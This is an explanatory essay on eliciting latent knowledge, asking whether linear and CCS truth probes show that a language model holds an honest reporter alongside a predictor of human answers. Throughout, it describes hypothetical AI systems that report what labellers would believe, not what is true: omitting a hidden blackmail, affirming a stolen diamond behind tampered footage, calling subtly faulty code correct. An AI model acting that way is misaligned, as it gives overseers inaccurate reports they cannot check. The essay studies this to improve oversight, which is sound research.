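# Do truth probes show that an honest reporter already exists inside a language model?

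## Two models of the same answers, and what it means for one network to hold both

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. The problem arises because developers train models on answers that people wrote or approved, and people are sometimes wrong. A model trained this way may learn to report what it has worked out about the world, or it may learn to predict what a person would say. As long as the people are right, both methods produce the same answers, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which one the model learned.

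Since 2022, researchers have looked inside language models for the difference between answering honestly and predicting what a person would answer. They record the numbers that a model computes while it processes a statement, and they fit a small classifier, called a probe, to sort true statements from false ones. In some experiments, the probe recovers the correct answer while the model outputs the wrong answer that a person would expect. These results might mean that a single network already contains both an honest answerer and a predictor of human answers, and that researchers only have to find where the honest answerer is. But "contains" can mean several things, and the weaker meanings are much easier to establish than the one that would be useful.

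### The blackmail example

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in 2021 with an imaginary system that takes in several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The developer splits a recording in two, has people answer questions about the later part, and trains the system to reproduce their answers from the earlier part. Suppose the system becomes good enough to predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and a user asks how her day will go. The question is whether the system will mention the blackmail.

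That depends on how the system arrives at its answers. Christiano's *intended model* has two parts: a world model, which works out what is true, and a translation from the world model into ordinary language. If the world model contains the blackmail, the answer does too. The *instrumental model* has much the same world model, but it answers by predicting the output of the process that produced the training labels, which here is a person looking at footage. If the blackmailer is careful, that person would notice nothing and would write that Alice had an ordinary day, so the instrumental model gives the same answer even though its world model contains the blackmail.

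A few cases show where the two agree and where they part. In the first three rows the world model has the facts right.

| What happens | Question | Human labeller | Intended model | Instrumental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice boards the train in front of the camera | Did Alice take the train? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A room holds six chairs, one of them out of the labeller's sight | How many chairs are there? | Five | Six | Five |
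| Someone blackmails Alice and hides it well | Is anyone blackmailing Alice? | No | Yes | No |
| Alice takes the train, but the world model has her driving home | Did Alice take the train? | Yes | No | No |

Most training data resembles the example of the train in front of the camera, where both models give the same answer, so it cannot separate them. Human labels can even favour the wrong model. If the training set includes the question about the chairs, where the human label is wrong, the instrumental model reproduces the label and training penalises the intended model for answering correctly.

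An intended model is honest in the sense that it reports its own world model, so it is wrong whenever the world model is wrong (last row). Experimenters generally cannot see the world model's contents, so they score honesty by comparing answers with the facts. This works for easy facts, which a capable model has surely learned, but a wrong answer about a hard fact might mean either dishonesty or ignorance.

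Many developers use a labelling process in which people rate a model's outputs instead of writing answers. The instrumental model then produces whatever the raters would reward. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the worry that a model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and that a model that people rate may output errors the raters cannot detect.

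### One world model, two heads

Both models have to work out whether someone is going to blackmail Alice, which is the hard part. They differ only in how they turn the contents of the world model into an answer. Christiano therefore described a single network with one shared world model and two *heads*, the parts that produce answers from it. The intended head translates what the world model contains, while the instrumental head predicts what the labeller would say. When the network is asked whether anyone is blackmailing Alice, one head outputs "yes" and the other outputs "no", both from the same shared computation.

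This gives an exact and demanding meaning to the idea that one network holds both models. The network has to compute each head, and a researcher has to be able to read each one separately.

Christiano proposed building the two-headed network as part of a training method in which the heads must agree on a carefully labelled set of questions. He did not claim that ordinary training produces such a network by itself. The proposal has two difficulties even in theory. Heads that agree on every training question may be two copies of the same model. The heads may also take different numbers of bits to specify, which would bias training toward one of them.

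### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system relies on a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage also looks good. To catch these plans, the developer adds a *reporter*, a second head on the predictor that answers questions about what is really happening, and trains it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

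Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone. They are the intended model and the instrumental model under other names.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two futures that look identical on camera. The diamond is on the pedestal in the first and gone in the second. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator outputs "yes" for both, because it bases its answer on what a person would see. The direct translator outputs "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

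The vault's predictor mainly outputs video, so it has no need to answer questions as a human would until someone attaches a reporter. A language model, by contrast, learned from human text, and its ordinary output may already come from something like an instrumental head. It is still an open question whether the model also contains anything like an intended head.

The vault example also gives "know" a workable meaning. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's answer as a failure of honesty only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. If a predictor gets the footage right by working out how a convincing fake will look, it must represent the swap somewhere.

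But a fact in the predictor's picture of the world may still take a lot of work to turn into an answer. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor might instead store what occupies each point in space, and the reporter would then have to search those points to recover the human category. That search is short for a diamond but would presumably be much longer for blackmail. A network with only an instrumental head may well store the missing diamond or the blackmail in this raw form, because these facts help predict what people will see. Finding the information in a network therefore doesn't show that the network has an intended head.

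### How a probe reads a network

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. It then processes these lists in a long series of steps called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and passes each token's list separately through an ordinary neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains that both steps add their results to a running total. The list after layer 12 is therefore the original list plus everything the first twelve layers have added.

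The numbers in these lists are activations. A researcher who studies truth has to choose which layer and token to take them from. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the final token, as is common, because activations there can include information from the whole statement.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. A brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point it measures, but a researcher studying a language model has the exact value of every activation, so the problems with probes don't come from imprecise measurement.

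This example of a probe uses invented activations of only two numbers each. "Paris is in France" produces (4, 1) and "Penguins are birds" produces (2, 1), so the average for true statements is (3, 1). "Paris is in Spain" produces (1, 1) and "Penguins are fish" produces (1, 3), so the average for false statements is (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, −1), the *truth direction*, which points from the false statements towards the true ones in the space of activations.

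A new statement, "Toronto is in Canada", has activations (2.5, 1), so its score is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The cutoff is 2.5, the score of the point midway between the two averages, (2, 1.5). Since 4 is above 2.5, the probe classifies the statement as true.

Real probes work the same way with longer lists. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction from the averages of fifty labelled examples, then computes one weighted sum per answer. *LUMOS* (2026) uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting weights to labels. It takes one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, fits one probe per layer, and keeps the layer that does best on questions not used for fitting. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It looks for a direction that gives consistent answers when the same question appears once with "yes" and once with "no".

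The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three true statements score 1.5, 0.9 and −0.2, and two false ones score 0.3 and −1.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

This measure only assesses how a probe ranks statements, so a probe can score a perfect 1.0 on new statements and still call them all true if the cutoff has shifted. A score below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. A probe at 0.1 has picked up as much information as a probe at 0.9, but someone who used it as a reporter without knowing that the direction had flipped would get systematically wrong answers.

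### From a probe score to an honest reporter

Probes are good at testing whether information is present in a network, and Barez and colleagues count this among their proper uses. But a high score still needs careful interpretation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several criticisms of the method, including weak baselines and the choice of classifier. The classifier matters because a complicated probe can compute a property from more basic information. In the vault, a large enough probe could do the whole search through points in space, and the researcher would then have built an intended head instead of finding one. A linear probe can do little of this computation, so when it succeeds on a fair test, the network has probably done most of it. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in some form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

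To fit and score a probe, researchers need statements already known to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such statements many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Another is being what a human labeller would say, which is exactly what the instrumental head computes. A probe could therefore separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly while reading the instrumental head. This seems to me the most serious worry for the two-headed picture, because more data of the same kind would not remove it.

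Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe score alone cannot show that the model uses the representation, so researchers intervene on the activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the activations' component along the probe's direction. For "Toronto is in Canada", that turns (2.5, 1) into (0.9, 1.8), which scores zero along (2, −1). If the model then does worse at some task, the removed information probably mattered for that task. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another route. In activation patching, researchers instead copy the component along the direction from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and check whether the output changes.

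A two-headed network would complicate these tests. If the output follows the instrumental head, erasing what feeds the intended head might leave the answer about blackmail unchanged. A better test would look at other outputs that depend on the fact, such as a prediction of what Alice does next week.

A truth direction fitted on geography might fail on arithmetic, or on geography sentences that contain "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* checks for this by fitting a probe on one task and measuring its AUROC on another, and by comparing the angles between the directions found for different tasks. If the model stores truth along the same line for two subjects but with the sign reversed, Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement treats that as two different codes, and a reporter would have to identify which one applies.

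*Does it hold where humans cannot check?* A probe that reads the instrumental head could pass most of the tests above, including transfer between subjects. The two heads give different answers only where the labeller is wrong, and there the labels can't be used to tell which head the probe is reading. Checking for coherence partly avoids this problem, because we can require a probe to treat the number of stars in the Milky Way as either even or odd without knowing which it is. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what most people believe can be coherent too. Experimenters can also choose questions whose answers they know and fit the probe with labels from someone who knows less. This tests whether the probe follows the truth or the labeller's mistakes, but extending the result to questions that nobody can answer is still an inference.

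A reporter that takes only fifty labels and a weighted sum to find is about as easy to find as one could be. But finding it also requires distinguishing the honest direction from similar directions. If that takes correct labels on questions that people get wrong, adding more labels on easy questions will not be enough.

The *coexistence claim* is that one network computes both an honest answer and a predicted human answer, and that a researcher can recover each separately. It holds only if the network contains information about what is true, not just about what people would say, and the two readouts differ on questions that people get wrong. The claim does not imply that the honest readout works on every subject, or that anyone can find it without already knowing some of the answers.

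The *cheap-reporter claim* is that a small addition, fitted with little data, makes the network answer honestly even where humans cannot check. For this to hold, the addition must also work on new kinds of question, including unverifiable ones, without needing to be large or to be fitted with much data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes close to this claim when it suggests that probes may be a promising approach to ELK because they generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. The coexistence claim could be true of a network even if this one were false, because the network could have an honest head that only someone who already had the answers could find.

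## What an honest reporter would cost in theory

Many different models can give the same answers in training, and training tends to find the simpler ones. Theorists often measure a model's simplicity by the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to describe it. In the most basic version of this idea, each extra bit halves a model's probability before any data are considered. Whether training finds the intended or the instrumental model then depends on which takes fewer bits.

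### The price of each head

Christiano supposed, for illustration, that the world model in his two-headed network takes a trillion bits, the intended head 10,000 and the instrumental head 1,000. Both the intended and instrumental models include the world model, so its size doesn't affect their relative probability, however large it is. The 9,000-bit difference between the heads makes the instrumental model 2^9,000 times as probable.

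The instrumental head is simpler to specify because the world model already simulates people. The world model has to predict what people will say in order to predict what happens around Alice. The instrumental head can therefore pass the question to a simulated labeller as a string of characters and copy out the reply, without representing what the words mean. The intended head has to specify what "blackmail", "train" and every other word correspond to in the world model. An intended model in effect has to specify how language works twice, in its simulated people and in its head.

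Christiano's scheme tries to avoid specifying the same information twice. It imagines writing the network in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and the half of the world model that doesn't describe people, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the missing half at random and starts again whenever the two heads disagree on the training questions.

If only one filling in 1,024 passes a test, discarding the failures leaves 1/1,024 as many to choose from, so specifying the right one takes 10 fewer bits. Here a filling passes if the simulated people use language the way the intended head does. A random 10,000-bit head has a 2^−10,000 chance of getting language right, and Christiano supposed that randomly generated people have about the same chance. If so, stage two takes 10,000 fewer bits, or N/2 − 10,000.

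| Network | Heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental model | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended model | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, free to disagree | 11,000 | 0 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, forced to agree in training | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

This is a tie, which is all Christiano claimed for this part of the scheme. Even the tie depends on his guess about random people. If one in 2^4,000 fillings produced people who spoke correctly, agreement would save only 4,000 bits, and the total would be N + 7,000.

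To break the tie, Christiano proposed adding questions that a simple labelling process gets wrong and a more elaborate one gets right. A head that predicts the simple process's labels would then fail in training, but one that predicts the elaborate process's labels would still fit the training data. Ruling out that second head required assumptions that Christiano called somewhat heroic.

### Ways around the agreement test

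*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021), which reports joint work with Christiano, treats the scheme as a contest. A defender proposes a rule for weighing models, and an attacker looks for an unwanted model that the rule ranks at least as high as the intended one.

Hubinger thought it plausible that the 9,000-bit gap doesn't exist. A world model that includes people must contain a great deal about language, which the intended head might reuse. But if the model represents people neuron by neuron, that knowledge would not be in a form that is convenient to reuse. If it represents their reasoning more abstractly, it may include their mistakes, and a head copied from that reasoning would repeat them. Hubinger went on to assume that the gap is real.

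His most damaging objection to the original scheme is that the agreement test lets a network save many bits by stating a short condition, and a rival network can do the same with a different condition. For example, the rival could require the world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. Few world models can do this, so the requirement saves a large number of bits, S. Many of those bits concern language, since the model needs it to predict what people do and say. The honest network can impose this condition too, but requiring agreement then saves fewer additional bits.

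Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction requirement already settles 9,500 of the 10,000 bits about language. The instrumental rival takes N + 1,000 − S bits. The two-headed network takes N + 11,000 − S bits, minus the 500 that agreement can still save, or N + 10,500 − S. The gap returns and, at 9,500 bits, is slightly larger than before.

Hubinger tried to repair this by checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training inputs. But the heads shouldn't have to agree on questions that people would misunderstand, so the repaired scheme has to exempt them. The scheme then allows a simulated human with "rocks for brains", who understands nothing, so every question is exempt and the heads never have to agree. This makes the condition so easy to satisfy that it saves almost nothing, which Hubinger considered basically fatal to the repair.

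He also found smaller problems with the scheme. Dividing the network between the two stages may use up bits, although he thought that letting the network grow, with a penalty proportional to its size, might prevent this. The scheme could also favour simulated people who avoid complicated situations. If they always decline to live for a million years, the network doesn't have to compute what a million-year-old would do.

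These objections mean we can't rely on a preference for simplicity to produce an intended head. But they all concern one scheme for making training neutral between the heads, and the sizes of the heads were guesses. They don't show that ordinary training never produces an intended head.

### Pointing to a head that already exists

A researcher with a trained network doesn't have to specify the world model, because training has already produced it. The remaining description length is the number of bits needed to specify a reporter given the network. If the network computes k candidate answers and one of them is honest, pointing to that one takes about log₂(k) bits, which is one bit for two candidates and 10 bits for 1,024. If the network has the world model but no intended head, the researcher has to build the translation, which still takes the full 10,000 bits by Christiano's figure.

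Picking out an existing candidate can take far fewer labels than learning a translation. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so ten well-chosen labels could pick one candidate out of 1,024. Learning a translation that takes 10,000 bits to specify would need at least 10,000 labels, unless some of the information came from elsewhere. If a probe succeeds after fifty labels, the labels haven't taught it to translate. Most of the information must have come from the activations, so such results look like support for the coexistence claim, although the activations might have supplied the human answer.

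Pointing to a direction takes few bits only if something has also narrowed the candidates to a short list. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, and a researcher specifies a direction only by giving each weight a plus or minus sign. There are 2^4,096 such directions, so picking an arbitrary one takes 4,096 bits.

### Burns's case for a short list

Burns (2022), first author on the CCS paper, argued in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that logical consistency would rule out most of a network's features as candidates for truth. A feature that represents truth must mark a statement's negation as false whenever it marks the statement as true, and most features lack this structure. A network might also benefit from tracking whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but it would seldom benefit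 from tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it.

Burns therefore expected a search for logically consistent features to return a handful. The search would find one, then look for another uncorrelated with it, and so on. If one of them is the model's own belief, picking it out takes perhaps one to three bits of information. He thought that even 10 bits wouldn't change the problem much.

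Burns expected a very capable model to represent what it believes because doing so would help it predict text. Suppose the model sees a series of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question. If it knows the answer, it should continue the pattern, and representing which answers are correct would help it do that. This was a forecast about models that know more than people. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. In the terms used here, they would have had an instrumental head but no intended one.

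The number of candidates is a smaller problem for this argument than it may seem. A language model learns from a vast number of writers and might well track what a physician, a textbook and a conspiracy theorist would each assert. But choosing among a million such candidates would take only 20 bits, because the number of bits grows logarithmically with their number.

Mixtures of truth and human belief are harder to dismiss. Given a feature for each, anyone can define a mixture that follows truth on some subjects and human belief on the others. A hundred subjects allow 2^100 mixtures, all of which obey the rule about negation, so choosing one takes 100 bits. Burns could reply that a network has no use for most mixtures and so won't represent them. But a search could still return one, because arbitrary features provably can satisfy the consistency condition in CCS.

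The honest feature may also be missing from the list, in which case no number of bits will select it. Burns raised this possibility himself. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, uses concepts that have no connection to language to play better than any person, and a language model might similarly know things without computing whether a sentence about them is true. In a review posted under the essay, one reader guessed that language models don't contain a "truth" vector, but still thought the question worth settling by experiment.

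If the feature is on the list, picking it out takes a few more bits of information. Burns passed on a suggestion from Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, for doing this without labels. On questions too hard for any person, the human-belief feature should be near 50–50, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should be far from it. This works when people know that they don't know the answer. In the vault, a person looks at the faked footage and is sure that the diamond is there, so both features are far from 50–50. A researcher could still use the test to identify the right feature on unsolved mathematics, say, and then use that feature on vaults, provided the same feature represents the model's beliefs about both subjects. But the test could also select a feature for what an overconfident pundit would say, since that would be far from 50–50 too.

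Labels on ordinary questions can't supply the missing bits. Suppose two directions remain, one for truth and one for the human answer, and each label has a 1% chance of not matching the direction it is supposed to follow. When truth and the human answer agree, the label is equally probable under both directions, so even ten thousand such labels leave the odds between them unchanged. These labels help to eliminate directions for irrelevant properties, such as sentence length, but they can't distinguish these two, a situation known as perfect aliasing.

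A correct label on a question that people get wrong has probability 0.99 under the truth direction and 0.01 under the human-answer direction. It multiplies the odds in favour of the truth direction by 99, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence. One such label therefore helps more to distinguish the two directions than any number of labels on easy questions. If the labeller shares the common mistake, their label multiplies those odds by 1/99, and the researcher becomes more confident in the human-answer direction.

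### Why finding truth in a network proves little

Both heads use the same world model, so a network should contain information about what is true whether or not it has an intended head.

The weight of a finding depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Finding | Probability with both heads | Probability with only an instrumental head | Likelihood ratio |
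|---|---|---|---|
| A probe separates ordinary true and false statements | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| A probe gives the correct answer where people are wrong and the model outputs their mistake | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

Someone who starts out 20% confident that a network has both heads should move to about 22% after the finding in the top row, but to about 56% after the finding in the bottom row. The top-row finding is much stronger evidence that the network knows the subject than that it has a second head. A network that knew nothing about the subject might have a 0.05 chance of passing that test, so the result favours a knowledgeable network with an instrumental head over an ignorant one by a factor of 17.

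Most of the disagreement about the stronger finding is about the 0.10. A world model may store some facts along simple directions even when no part of the network turns them into answers, and a probe can find one of these directions. If this is common, the right figure might be 0.40, which would lower the ratio to 1.25. The probe reports the fact in question correctly whether it has found an intended head or only a stored fact, so the difference hardly matters for that fact. But only an intended head would answer other questions too.

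### A probe can be a human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test a training strategy by searching for one coherent case in which it fails. In their usual case, the predictor and the labeller reason with different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of linked variables used to calculate probabilities. As long as the labeller makes no mistakes on the training scenes, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score, so something other than the data has to favour the translator.

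Penalising complicated reporters is a natural response, but it favours a translator over a human simulator only while the translator is simpler. A simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a translator only has to specify how each human concept is represented in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues argue that the translation can keep growing as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger, while the person's model stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator is simpler.

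A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so it can't simulate a person. This very strict penalty would give some protection in the vault, but it gives much less in a language model, which learned to predict human writing and may already have computed what a person would say. In that case, the probe only has to extract the result.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, the first encoding whether a statement is true and the second whether people believe it. On easy statements the two agree, so true ones produce (1, 2) and false ones (−1, −2). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the probe's direction, (2, 4), with a cutoff of 0. A true statement that people disbelieve produces (1, −2) and scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so the probe classifies it as false because it gives belief more weight than truth.

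Now suppose the network encodes truth more strongly than belief, so that true statements produce (2, 1) and false ones (−2, −1). The direction becomes (4, 2), and the disbelieved truth, at (2, −1), scores 6, so the probe is right this time. The labels are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the two signals differs.

Researchers also choose which layer to read. An early layer may not hold the facts, because a network could represent what people will believe before it represents what is true. Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample to a similar idea, which was to favour reporters that read the early parts of the predictor's computation. In their counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided.

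Better labellers help only up to a point. The person who carried out the tampering can correctly label a scene that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating someone who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would still miss a trick that no person understands.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if a single coherent case defeats it, however improbable, so these counterexamples show what could happen but not how often a probe on an actual language model behaves like a human simulator. Burns chose to rely on the regularities that trained networks happen to have. Those regularities may well rule out many of these cases in practice, but it would take experiments to find out how many.

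### When the concepts do not match

Pointing to a feature also assumes that the network has one for the thing being asked about. Christiano describes a person who has no concept of bacteria and an AI that tracks which bacteria live where. The best translation into that person's terms is that Alice is sick, and the rest of the AI's information looks like noise. "Is Alice sick?" still has an honest answer, but someone has to specify which arrangements of bacteria count as sickness. The intended head's bits encode this kind of specification, and more bits are needed when the AI's concepts differ more from the person's.

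An AI might also use broader concepts than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagined one that forecasts the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. No single feature in that AI would correspond to what Alice believes. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither broader nor finer than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. In 2021, they thought language models might mostly use human concepts but could become less comprehensible as they became more capable than people.

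A language model is more likely than the vault's predictor to share our concepts, because it learned from our descriptions. But where its concepts differ from ours, a prediction of what a person would say has an advantage over the honest answer. The prediction is in human concepts by definition, so it stays easy to read when the honest answer becomes hard to extract. Probing experiments on capital cities and simple arithmetic don't test this, because the model's concepts match ours there.

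### An impossibility theorem and what it leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalizes the argument about the human simulator. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in a situation affect one another, what an agent decides and what earns it a reward. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer scores its answers. The engineer judges every snippet in training correctly but would miss the subtle faults in some later snippets.

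They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. An agent is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible reward under every distribution of cases considered. Their theorem covers the case where the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some elsewhere. In that case, a training strategy that doesn't favor any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

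The proof compares two goals. One rewards the answer that the evidence best supports, and the other rewards the answer that the evaluator would give. These answers always coincide in training, so an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is also optimal for the honest goal there. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce this agent. If the agent is then shown code with a fault that the engineer would miss, it answers that the code is correct, even though a fault is more probable according to its own model of the world.

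Friedl and colleagues prove a harsher result for evaluators that make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent then simulates the evaluator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. This result needs extra technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects only its reward.

The main theorem's impossibility result holds even though some of its assumptions make the problem easier. The agent and the developers share the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them, so their concepts can't be mismatched. The agent also observes its inputs correctly.

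The theorem depends mostly on indifference, though, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either agent. Their abstract describes the result as covering strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour, but a strategy of that kind can still favour simple agents. With Christiano's figures it would favour the evaluation simulator by 9,000 bits, and with other figures it would favour the honest agent. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. The agents' complexities in bits bear on how often that happens, but nobody has measured them.

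The theorem need not apply to methods that read a model's internals, because two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a strategy can reward one kind of computation over the other. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback based on interpretability as future work but offer no such method.

Reading activations doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. If a researcher fits a probe to labels on which truth and the human answer agree, the same ambiguity arises between two directions in the network instead of two agents. The theorem doesn't formally cover this case, but the reasoning carries over. The labels don't distinguish the two directions, so which one the probe finds depends on whatever else influences the fit, such as which signal is stronger. An unsupervised search such as CCS has no evaluator whose mistakes it could copy, but it still has to use some property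 that the honest direction has and the human-answer direction lacks.

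## Searching for truth without labels

A search that uses no labels can't copy a labeller's mistakes. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns gave another reason to avoid labels. People can't label questions that only a far more capable system could answer, so a method that needs labels has to learn from easier questions and generalize to the harder ones. A method without labels treats both kinds the same way, so its success on questions that people can check is at least some evidence that it works on the rest. Burns also wanted a method that ignored the model's output, because the output of a model like GPT-3 is essentially a prediction of what people would say.

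A search without labels can still find human opinion instead of truth. Burns accepted this and said that CCS had not yet been shown to tell the two apart.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations at the last token of each. One text is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

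The two texts also end in different words. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. In an invented example, the activation is a single number. For "Are cats mammals?" it is 7 after "Yes" and 2 after "No", and for "Are cats reptiles?" it is 5 and 4. The "Yes" average is 6 and the "No" average is 3, so the pairs become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This removes the effect of the final word, and the numbers that remain happen to be positive for true answers and negative for false ones.

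CCS then fits a linear probe and squeezes its weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. The fit minimises a penalty, or loss, with two terms for each pair:

- consistency: [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence: [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also satisfies this, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

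If the probe gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2 for the question about mammals, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Outputting 0.5 twice would give a loss of 0.25. CCS averages the loss over all the pairs and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce it. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

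The probe's p(yes) and 1 − p(no) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". CCS averages them, which here gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and treats any average above 0.5 as a "yes".

The loss doesn't settle which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe for falsehood also gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and reported the better result, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also sketched a way to choose without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one is true and the other is false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This assumes that the probe handles compound statements correctly. It also wouldn't show whether the probe tracks human opinion instead of truth, since people who believe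 only one of the statements would also reject the claim that both are true.

### How well it did

The six models in the original tests are small by current standards. GPT-J predicts the next token, RoBERTa and DeBERTa fill in missing words, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with each model's zero-shot answer, which is the answer word the model assigned the higher probability with no worked examples in the prompt. They corrected these answers for any general bias towards one word.

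CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a supervised classifier on the same activations. These averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Much of CCS's lead over the models' own answers came from T5, where it was 12.7 points ahead. Its lead on the other four models averaged just under 2 points, and it was behind on RoBERTa. CCS's accuracy also varied less across prompt wordings, with a spread of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

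A CCS probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so CCS wasn't just finding a quirk of each dataset. But the right answer in these datasets is generally the one a careful reader would give, so a probe that read the instrumental head could have produced the same scores.

### A prompt that damages the output but not the probe

Burns and colleagues also tried to make a model's output worse without changing its stored knowledge. They put absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, that the square root of banana was 42, and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly too, even if it has computed the right answer.

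The table gives accuracy in per cent. The output columns show the models' corrected zero-shot answers.

| Model | Output | Output with prefix | CCS | CCS with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

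The evidence that CCS resists misleading prompts comes from one model, UnifiedQA. When a misleading prefix was added to the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell by 9.5 points, while the accuracy of CCS rose by 1.7. The prefix hardly reduced the output accuracy of the other five models, and two of them did slightly better with it, so they barely test whether CCS resists misleading prompts.

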